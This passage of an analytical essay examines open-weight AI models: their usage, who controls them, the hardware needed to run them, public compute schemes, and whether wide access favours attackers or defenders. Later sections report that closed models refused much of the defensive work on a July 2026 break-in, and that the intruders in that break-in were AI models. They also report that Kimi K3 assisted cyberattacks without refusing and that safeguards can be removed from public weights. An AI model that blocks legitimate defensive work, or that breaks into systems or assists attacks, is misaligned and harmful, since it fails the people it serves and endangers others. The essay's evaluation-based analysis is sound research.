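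Björkegren's own study looks at investors, comparing US government bond yields around 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 for open ones. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more firms to borrow for their own AI projects, but the study can't show which. Other news around the release dates may also have affected yields. Björkegren found only a faint and uncertain sign that American technology shares did worse around open releases. Clearer evidence of this would be more relevant to prices than the bond yields are, since it might mean that investors expected lower profits.

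### Mozilla's figures

In July 2026 Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, announced that these models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. The two figures shouldn't be paired, because they cover different periods. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, reports that the usage figure is from late 2025, while the revenue figure is from May to September 2025, when open models accounted for about a fifth of use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* pairs the 4 per cent with a fifth. The revenue figure apparently comes from Nagle and Yue, whose $24.8 billion estimate Mozilla also repeats, so Mozilla's announcement doesn't independently confirm their findings.

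The 4 per cent figure is probably out of date as well. By June 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, open models had 69 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost about 16 per cent as much as closed models, after weighting for use. If that ratio still held, open models would now earn roughly a quarter of the revenue. The ratio may have changed since 2025, but a 4 per cent share of revenue would be hard to reconcile with such a large share of tokens.

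Counting tokens also overstates how many people have switched, because one programming agent can use more tokens in an hour than a person chatting does in weeks. Shrivastava reports that Google had 28.7 per cent of requests on OpenRouter, and Anthropic and OpenAI had about another 20 per cent. Use of open models has grown considerably among software developers who compare prices, but OpenRouter's figures don't show that the general public has switched.

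In Mozilla's survey of developers, only 51 per cent of organisations adopting open models had put them into regular use, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Among large companies the figures were 57 and 73 per cent. One reason may be that, according to Krikorian, customers pay closed providers for technical support, legal compliance and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. A company hosting an open model could sell these services too, which would make switching easier and further limit what closed providers could charge.

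### Chinese laboratories

A company that moves from Claude to Qwen replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one, but it depends less on the new supplier. Once the company has Qwen on its own machines, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can take the model offline in the way that American export controls took two Claude models offline in June 2026.

Chinese developers have power over the next model and over any slant or flaw in the current one. According to Lambert and Brand, 69 per cent of new adaptations on Hugging Face used Qwen as their base by February 2026. Many models that appear independent might therefore share Qwen's faults.

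Developers can also restrict use through licences. The RedMonk analysis notes that Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are stricter than those for its predecessor, and that Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest recent model but releases a smaller one freely. It also finds that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. China supports several of these laboratories, partly through an $8 billion state fund, and might want something in return.

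There are other suppliers. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. But RedMonk found that nearly all the largest and most capable open models were Chinese, with a few American exceptions. A buyer who needs a model of that size and capability, but can't use a Chinese one for legal or security reasons, has few options.

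### Hosts and other intermediaries

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so few organisations can run it themselves and most have to rent it from a host. The host can suspend customers' accounts and, unless technical protections prevent it, read their requests. A closed provider has the same kind of power, but a host's customers can switch to another host of the same model, often without rewriting much software.

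How well this protects customers depends on the hosts' relative sizes. Nagle and Yue know how many companies offered DeepSeek-V3 but not how much usage each one handled, so one host could be large and the other fifteen tiny. The hosts may also rent their machines from the same few cloud companies.

Longpre and colleagues point to another kind of intermediary, which compresses or converts models so that ordinary machines can run them. Three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. They influence which models people can easily use, though anyone with the original weights can do the same work.

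Mozilla thinks that power is moving to the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and actions. In one case Shrivastava describes, an outside developer's harness beat an AI laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a programming test. Within two months, the laboratory had adapted its harness to its newest model and overtaken the best outside harness. A closed developer could therefore keep customers through its tools even after open models had matched its models.

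### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and publishes its own open-weight models. With Hugging Face, it would also own the main platform where its competitors publish theirs.

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the site open, because open models create demand for its chips. But the owner of Hugging Face could give Nvidia's models more prominence, or favour versions that run best on Nvidia's hardware. It could also see which models are gaining users before anyone else. It could do all this without removing any competitor's models, and outsiders might find it hard to detect.

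Research on concentration could also become harder. Longpre and colleagues relied on Hugging Face's internal records because the public counts are less precise, and Lambert and Brand got their older data from the company. But Lambert and Brand have collected public counts themselves since July 2025, so some independent monitoring could continue if Nvidia stopped sharing the internal data.

Developers can leave Hugging Face more easily than they can leave Nvidia. They can publish the same files on another site, such as ModelScope, but they would still need chips, which in most cases would come from Nvidia.

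## What can people without computing power do with a free model?

Kimi K3 is free to download, but the newspaper in the earlier example could not run it on any computer in its office. The newspaper would need a roomful of specialised chips, or a host that has them. Open weights therefore benefit people with computing power much more than people without it.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which takes half a byte for each. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would therefore need:

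2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, or 18 chips

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the actual download at 1.56 terabytes, which raises the number of H100s needed to 20. The format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of the model probably use more than four bits. The chips need further memory to keep track of each conversation, and one user estimates in *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* that running the model would take about 21. H100s usually come eight to a server, so in practice a buyer would need 24.

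According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s, which have less memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more linked chips for efficient service.

K3 would be even more expensive to run if it used all its parameters at once. It has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the active parameters at 104 billion, less than 4 per cent of the total. Using so few parameters at a time greatly reduces the calculation required but hardly reduces the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

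If each chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. With vLLM, K3 wrote for a single user at up to 370 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, using a small model to draft several tokens ahead for K3 to check. At that speed, the newspaper would get 1.3 million tokens an hour, which Moonshot would sell for about $20, so it would pay about three times as much to run the model itself.

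Running a model costs less per user when many people share the chips. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve many users at the same time. A university with thousands of regular users might save money by running K3 itself, but a newspaper with thirty reporters would not.

There are cheaper ways to run K3, but they are slow. The forum post *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* suggests second-hand servers with ordinary memory. K3's active parameters take up about 52 gigabytes, and a server of this kind can read roughly 410 gigabytes a second, so without a graphics card it could produce at most about eight tokens a second. At that speed, a programming job that used a million tokens would take 35 hours, compared with 45 minutes at vLLM's top speed.

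Most people will therefore use a host. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Summarising a 2,000-word council report with K3 might take 2,700 input tokens and 5,500 output tokens, including 5,000 for reasoning, which would cost about nine cents. The newspaper could easily afford that, but it would again depend on someone else's machines.

It could at least change hosts. Willison found seven on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, though most charged the same as Moonshot. The licence may limit price competition, because a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year.

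### Models that fit on a personal computer

Smaller models need much less memory. The table repeats the calculation for three of them. A.X K2 comes from a South Korean government project, Apertus (in two sizes) from Swiss public universities, and EXAONE 4.0 from the Korean company LG.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware that could hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |
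| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 344 GB | 5 H100s |
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 H100 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 16 GB | a powerful gaming graphics card |
| Apertus, smaller version | 8 billion | 4 GB | an ordinary laptop |

Epoch AI has measured how long models that run on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 take to match the abilities of a frontier model. Its latest figure, from data ending in August 2025, is 6 to 12 months. For example, EXAONE 4.0, which can run on one such card, scored 74 per cent on a difficult science test in July 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models in the world, had scored 75 per cent. By August 2025 GPT-5 had reached 85 per cent.

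The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The measurement is also more than a year old. Open-weight models in general lag by only four months, but that figure includes models as large as K3, which no personal computer can run at a useful speed.

Most computers don't have the $2,500 graphics card needed to run the personal-computer models compared in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and in many poor countries the card costs more than an average person earns in a year. Epoch AI is therefore too optimistic when it describes these models as accessible to billions of people. Much weaker models do run on cheap laptops and some phones.

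People who can afford the card get the same privacy and independence as an organisation that runs open weights on its own machines. If they can do without the latest abilities, this is as close as most individuals can get to owning their AI outright.

### Getting more from the same weights

Two organisations with identical copies of K3 can get very different amounts of work out of it. If a university laboratory has 16 suitable chips and a drug company has 1,600, the company can run a hundred copies and investigate a hundred possible drugs while the laboratory investigates one.

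It can also use all the copies on one hard problem. If a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone must also be able to recognise a correct answer, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a business plan.

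A third option is to let each copy work for longer. Modern models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better when they reason for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough rule that multiplying the computing power used for inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying the computing power for its initial training by five. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in training.

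Ord concludes that open weights become less valuable to users when a model's ability depends on heavy inference, because users have to pay for that inference themselves. K3 fits this description fairly well, since Moonshot launched it with maximum reasoning as the default.

Richer users can also buy better answers. Ord observes that people were used to getting the same AI help as everyone else for about a dollar a day, but OpenAI then began to charge ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. He expects the advantage of paying more to be largest in tasks that benefit from long, methodical work, especially where a computer can check the result. The advantage may be negligible for simple questions, and many methods of using extra inference stop improving the answer after a certain point.

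The same trend helps competition, because a company's size matters less when most of its costs come from serving customers. Ord thinks there may be more room for small companies, though they would still need to rent chips at a competitive price.

### Cheaper AI for everyone

Falling costs give more people access to a given ability, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model of training:

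performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The first function, f_h, converts dollars into calculations and improves as chips get cheaper. The second function, f_a, converts calculations into performance and improves as researchers find better methods. Both have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of this progress. The *access effect* means that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* means that a given budget buys a better model. If efficiency improves tenfold, a developer with $10 million can build what would have cost $100 million, and one with $1 billion can build what would have cost $10 billion. The larger developer can still buy a hundred times as much. Leading developers have also increased their spending faster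 than others, which widens the gap further.

How much this matters depends on the task. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer gain much from doing it better. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring large rewards when AI systems compete directly, as in trading or law. This weakens Mark Zuckerberg's argument that lawsuits would become fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. The richer side could have its AI lawyer search more cases, test more arguments and prepare for more replies.

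### Who has the chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips have as much computing power as 17.1 million H100s, and that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the share owned by the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners.

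Other figures put China's share above 5 per cent. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for figures that give the United States 75 per cent of frontier AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey led by Konstantin Pilz, gave the same American and Chinese shares, but it counted large machines by location and covered only a small part of the world's total. The 5 per cent figure for China is better evidence of who owns the chips, though it leaves out those smuggled into the country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026) also notes that a company may put its data centres in another country.

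The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, although this figure doesn't reflect their size. In a chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

Universities have fallen behind companies too. In Pilz's survey, companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Choosing training data carefully can make up for some of the shortfall. Stanford HAI reports that this is how OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit institute Ai2, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

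Someone who owns no chips can rent them. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI chips, so others can still rent a good deal of capacity. But the laboratories' share may grow considerably within a few years, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, schools and small laboratories will have to bid against some of the world's richest companies for chips.

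### AI as public infrastructure

Governments build roads and fund basic research partly because private companies would supply too little of them. A company that pays for a discovery can't charge everyone who later benefits from it, so it spends less on research than would be best for society. Supporters of public AI apply the same reasoning to the computing power that scientists need.

Small languages have a different problem, because the cost of adapting a model is spread over few speakers. If it costs $5 million, that is ten cents per speaker for a language with 50 million speakers, but $83 per speaker for Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland. A company might reasonably decide not to adapt its model to Romansh, even though the model would be as useful to a Romansh speaker as to anyone else.

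People in poor countries may badly need a service they cannot afford. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls fair access to computing power and data essential for India and other developing countries.

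Chips are only part of the difficulty. A village school without reliable electricity or internet access gains nothing from a national computing cluster. Free chatbots from advertising companies already reach many people who have phones and an internet connection. The case for public money is strongest where commercial services are missing, unaffordable or unsuitable, for example when researchers need to examine a model's training data.

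### Public computing schemes

The US National AI Research Resource is meant to give academic researchers computing power, data and models. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot that began a year later was much smaller and relied partly on contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams, but the companies still decide how much they contribute.

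California has proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a group of experts to design it, preferably to be housed at the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. Even this planning depends on the legislature funding it. CalCompute therefore shows that legislators like the idea, but does not yet show how well it works.

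The European Union has gone further, selecting 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These centres combine supercomputers with technical help, and startups and small companies can apply to use them for free. JUPITER, the supercomputer behind the German one, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, but most of the existing centres suit smaller projects. The EU has also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, which would be large enough to train serious models.

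India subsidises access to chips that private companies own. Its government approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. The scheme now has more than 38,000 chips, which startups and researchers can rent for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per chip per hour. At that price, the 24 H100s needed for K3 would cost under $20 an hour. The government also allotted 4,096 H100s to the startup Sarvam AI to build models for Indian languages.

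India made wider access a main theme of its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. It refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation, and to a shared collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. Both are voluntary, and the declaration doesn't oblige any country to supply chips or money to another.

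### Public models

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40 per cent of the text was not in English. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can investigate its faults far more thoroughly than K3's.

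Apertus performed about as well as older open models of similar size, but much worse than frontier models. That may be good enough for translating official letters or studying how a model learns. A hospital or newspaper that wants the best answers would still choose a commercial model or K3.

South Korea has a more ambitious approach, in which companies build models under the government's "Sovereign AI foundation model" project. One of these is SK Telecom's A.X K2. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time. The model's designers chose the number of "attention heads", which relate words to one another, partly based on research published by Moonshot's Kimi team. That open research helped a public project build its own model in a way that the right to download a model would not have.

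### Objections to public provision

Public budgets for AI are tiny beside private ones. Kahn reports that Britain, worried about losing access to American models, points to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for sovereign AI. These total about $2 billion, while Epoch AI says annual investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion. India's 38,000 chips would provide about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI computing power even if each were as powerful as an H100. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a cluster that stays the same size will lose about nine-tenths of its share in two years.

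This is a serious objection to any plan to build a public model that competes at the frontier, but it matters less for running existing models. Each copy of K3 runs on 16 chips, so a cluster of 38,000 suitable chips could run more than 2,000 copies, enough to serve a great many schools and laboratories. Governments would probably achieve more by paying for such use than by spending the same money on a model that private models overtake within months.

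Public schemes also buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. Apertus and JUPITER both use Nvidia chips, so public money adds to Nvidia's sales. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Public ownership still reduces some kinds of dependence, because a supplier can refuse to sell more chips but can't easily take back those it has delivered. Buyers also have some choice between chip companies, since vLLM can run K3 on eight of AMD's MI355X chips, although TSMC makes AMD's chips too.

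The last objection is that the state may become the dominant provider. Officials who hand out scarce chips can reward friendly companies and refuse critics. In 2025 the Korean government chose five teams for its project and planned to eliminate some at each stage, which gives officials considerable influence over who builds the country's models. If schools and public offices all use one state model, the government could also read their requests or slant the answers.

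Independent scientific panels, rather than ministers, can decide who gets to use the chips, as they already do at many public supercomputers. Spreading the chips across several centres, as Europe has with its 19 AI factories, makes them harder for one government to control than a single national machine. Publishing the weights, as the Swiss universities did with Apertus, lets people use the model without relying on an official service they distrust. The smaller version of Apertus runs on a laptop, so they don't need to ask anyone for chips.

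## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal get in. Supporters of wide distribution accept this, but many think that giving such models to everyone would make everyone safer, because far more people want to protect systems than attack them. Opponents reply that a few attackers can do more damage than many defenders can prevent.

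### The claim and Amodei's reply

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter with Microsoft argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. They say open weights give such models to many teams, which can find and repair more flaws than the staff of a few AI companies could. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and they may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. One signatory, CrowdStrike, sells protection against cyberattacks, so it has expertise in the subject but also a commercial interest.

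In his essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, people would use it to strengthen and update their systems, which would become more secure than they are today. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, so they would get more out of the same models.

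In his post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei writes that broad access seems "at least as likely" to favour attackers as defenders. He worries most about biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials, while defending against it would take years. He wants developers to settle such questions by testing models before release. Tests can show what a model can do, but not how many people would misuse it or how quickly hospitals would fix their software.

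People disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of attack. The offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending, depends on who is fighting, how, and for what. The same model could therefore favour defenders in software security but attackers when the aim is to start an epidemic.

### When both sides get stronger

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both gain resources. One of their examples is the search for "zero days", flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. If the attacker finds a flaw that the defender has missed, the attacker can use it. If the defender finds it too, the defender repairs it. In their simplest model:

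usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Here N is the number of flaws in the software, A is the number the attacker finds and D is the number the defender finds. The fraction is the share that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
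| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the attacker finds more flaws while the defender is still missing most of them. As the tools improve further, they help the defender, who begins to run out of flaws to repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. In 1940 France had fortified only part of its eastern border, and Germany attacked where the fortifications stopped. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

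The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every point of attack, which they probably can't do in missile defence. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, about five missiles get through when ten missiles face ten interceptors, and about fifty get through when a hundred face a hundred. More spending on both sides then means more damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work.

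Even for software, their model makes some assumptions that favour defenders. It adds no new flaws, although programmers write new code every day, and it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. For example, a small hospital that never updates its computers gains nothing from a fix that someone else has written.

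Their assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic. An attacker and a defender who use the same model may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. This is an argument for letting defenders use any model that attackers have.

The model also has only one attacker, whereas wide distribution adds more. If the defender finds and repairs 50 of the 100 flaws and an attacker finds a random 50, that attacker can use about 25. Ten such attackers, searching independently, would together find nearly all of the 50 flaws the defender missed. Once the defender has repaired all 100, the number of attackers no longer matters. Distributing an AI model is therefore most dangerous while defenders are far from finding every flaw.

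### A million people with the same model

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers attacks so destructive that even one success would be unacceptable. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but some would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

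Bostrom thinks a weapon would not have to be that easy to make if it were destructive enough. If five people with moderate skills, working for a year, could make a pathogen able to kill billions, he expects some group would succeed within a few years unless governments became far better at preventing it.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. If each holder of a model has a chance p of using it to cause a catastrophe over some period, the chance that at least one of n holders does so is:

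1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand holders create a total risk of about 0.1 per cent. With a million holders the risk is about 63 per cent, and with ten million a catastrophe is almost certain. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million chance, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows with the number of holders.

The formula assumes that holders act independently, but they may act in groups or copy one another. If misusers always acted in groups of ten, a million holders would have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing any misuse, but each case would involve ten people.

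The formula also assumes that every holder is equally dangerous. A thousand vetted researchers are probably safer than a thousand members of the public, so restricted access is probably safer than the formula implies. But the risk may grow more slowly than the number of holders, because the millionth person to download a model may have no laboratory and little interest in biology, though a determined terrorist group would be among the first to download it.

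Finally, the formula leaves out any improvement in defence, which wide access might bring. But for a million holders to pose no more risk than a thousand, defenders would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. That may be possible for a flaw that one software update can close, but it is much harder to imagine for a new disease.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the world isn't vulnerable in this way. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has not yet seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a major problem, perhaps because there is little money in it.

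This record suggests that few people want to cause mass death, but it is less reassuring about what those people could do with better help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and the intention to kill on a large scale. Its biological attacks in the 1990s failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. A model that supplied the missing skill would make such a group more dangerous even if no more people wanted to join.

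### Compared with what?

A model may give dangerous information that is also in a textbook. The case for or against a release therefore depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues centred their 2024 framework for assessing open models on this risk. They also asked what defences already exist and how easily society could adapt them to a new threat.

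Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people who attempted a certain attack would succeed using a search engine, and 23 would succeed using a newly released model. The model's marginal risk is three more successes per 1,000 attempts, plus the risk from any attempts people would not have made without it. If another model that anyone can download already gives the same help, the new release adds almost no risk.

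This comparison prevents people from blaming AI for dangers that already exist, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 per cent over the one before, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. It therefore makes sense to compare a new model both with the latest alternatives and with a fixed starting point, such as an internet search without AI.

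### Cyberattacks

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well open-weight models can attack computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 short tasks AISI gave the models, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

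AISI also put the models in a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours or so. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. It kept up with a newer closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a while but stalled after step 11. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the technical skill for the next steps or the ability to keep working on a long task. The network had no human defenders and none of the alarms a well-protected company would have, so real attacks would be harder.

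A lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model that nobody can monitor. Defenders had more time for most of 2025.

Kimi K3, the next major open-weight model, narrowed the gap less than its general abilities might suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, based on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards were weak, and it helped with attacks without refusing. Stronger safeguards might not have lasted long, since users can remove many of them once the weights are public.

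Cheap models also let both sides do more. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which was less capable. At such prices, a volunteer who maintains free software could regularly check it for weaknesses, and a criminal could search thousands of companies for them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, both sides are moving down the table, but nobody knows how far down they are.

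Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the July 2026 break-in after closed models refused much of the work. Zuckerberg cites this as evidence that defenders rely on open models. The incident gives some support to the case for openness, because it shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders when they urgently need help, and that a model running on the victim's own machines can solve the problem. But the intruders were OpenAI's own models, so the incident provides little evidence of what criminals would do with open weights. A closed provider could also have solved the problem by giving trusted defenders a version that refused less.

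Software defenders have one great advantage, because they can copy a repair as easily as attackers can copy a model. If a volunteer uses AI to fix a flaw in OpenSSL, millions of servers can install the new version. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who thinks publishing software code usually helps defenders. Flaws in widely used software are hard to keep secret, and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army has less reason to publish a map of its minefields, because outsiders could teach it little.

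But a repair protects a system only if someone installs it. In March 2017 Microsoft released an update for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's health trusts, many of which had not installed the update. Zuckerberg may be right that AI will eventually make most software provably secure, but hospitals with old equipment and small water companies will probably be among the last to benefit. Greater computing power among defenders as a whole doesn't help these hospitals and water companies if Google and the army are the ones who have it.

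Wide access to AI will therefore probably favour defenders of software in the long run, as long as they use it. The danger is greatest in the months after a large jump in ability, when attackers can exploit flaws that most organisations haven't yet repaired. In April 2026, AISI reported two of the largest jumps it had seen, both in closed models. For models well behind the frontier, the benefits of openness to defenders are probably worth the risk. For a model that finds many flaws nobody knew about, there is a strong case for letting defenders use it first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that how to shift the balance towards defence matters more than which side is ahead, and giving defenders early access is one way to shift it.

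### Biological attacks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why experiments have failed. But making a pathogen also takes practical skills, such as keeping cells alive and noticing when something looks wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners those skills. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Because both groups had the internet, the trial measured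 marginal risk directly.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that were safe stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

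The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The AI group did do better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the trial tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range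 ran from a 26 per cent reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because it shows what written answers can only describe. On the task that required designing genetic material, models often gave wrong answers, which a beginner can't easily recognize. The trial did not include people with training in biology, who could make better use of the same models.

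The trial may understate what AI can do for a beginner now. Its models dated from August 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved considerably since. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. In other respects the trial may overstate the danger, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory, were offered a selection of materials that included the right ones, and did not have to combine the steps into one project. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

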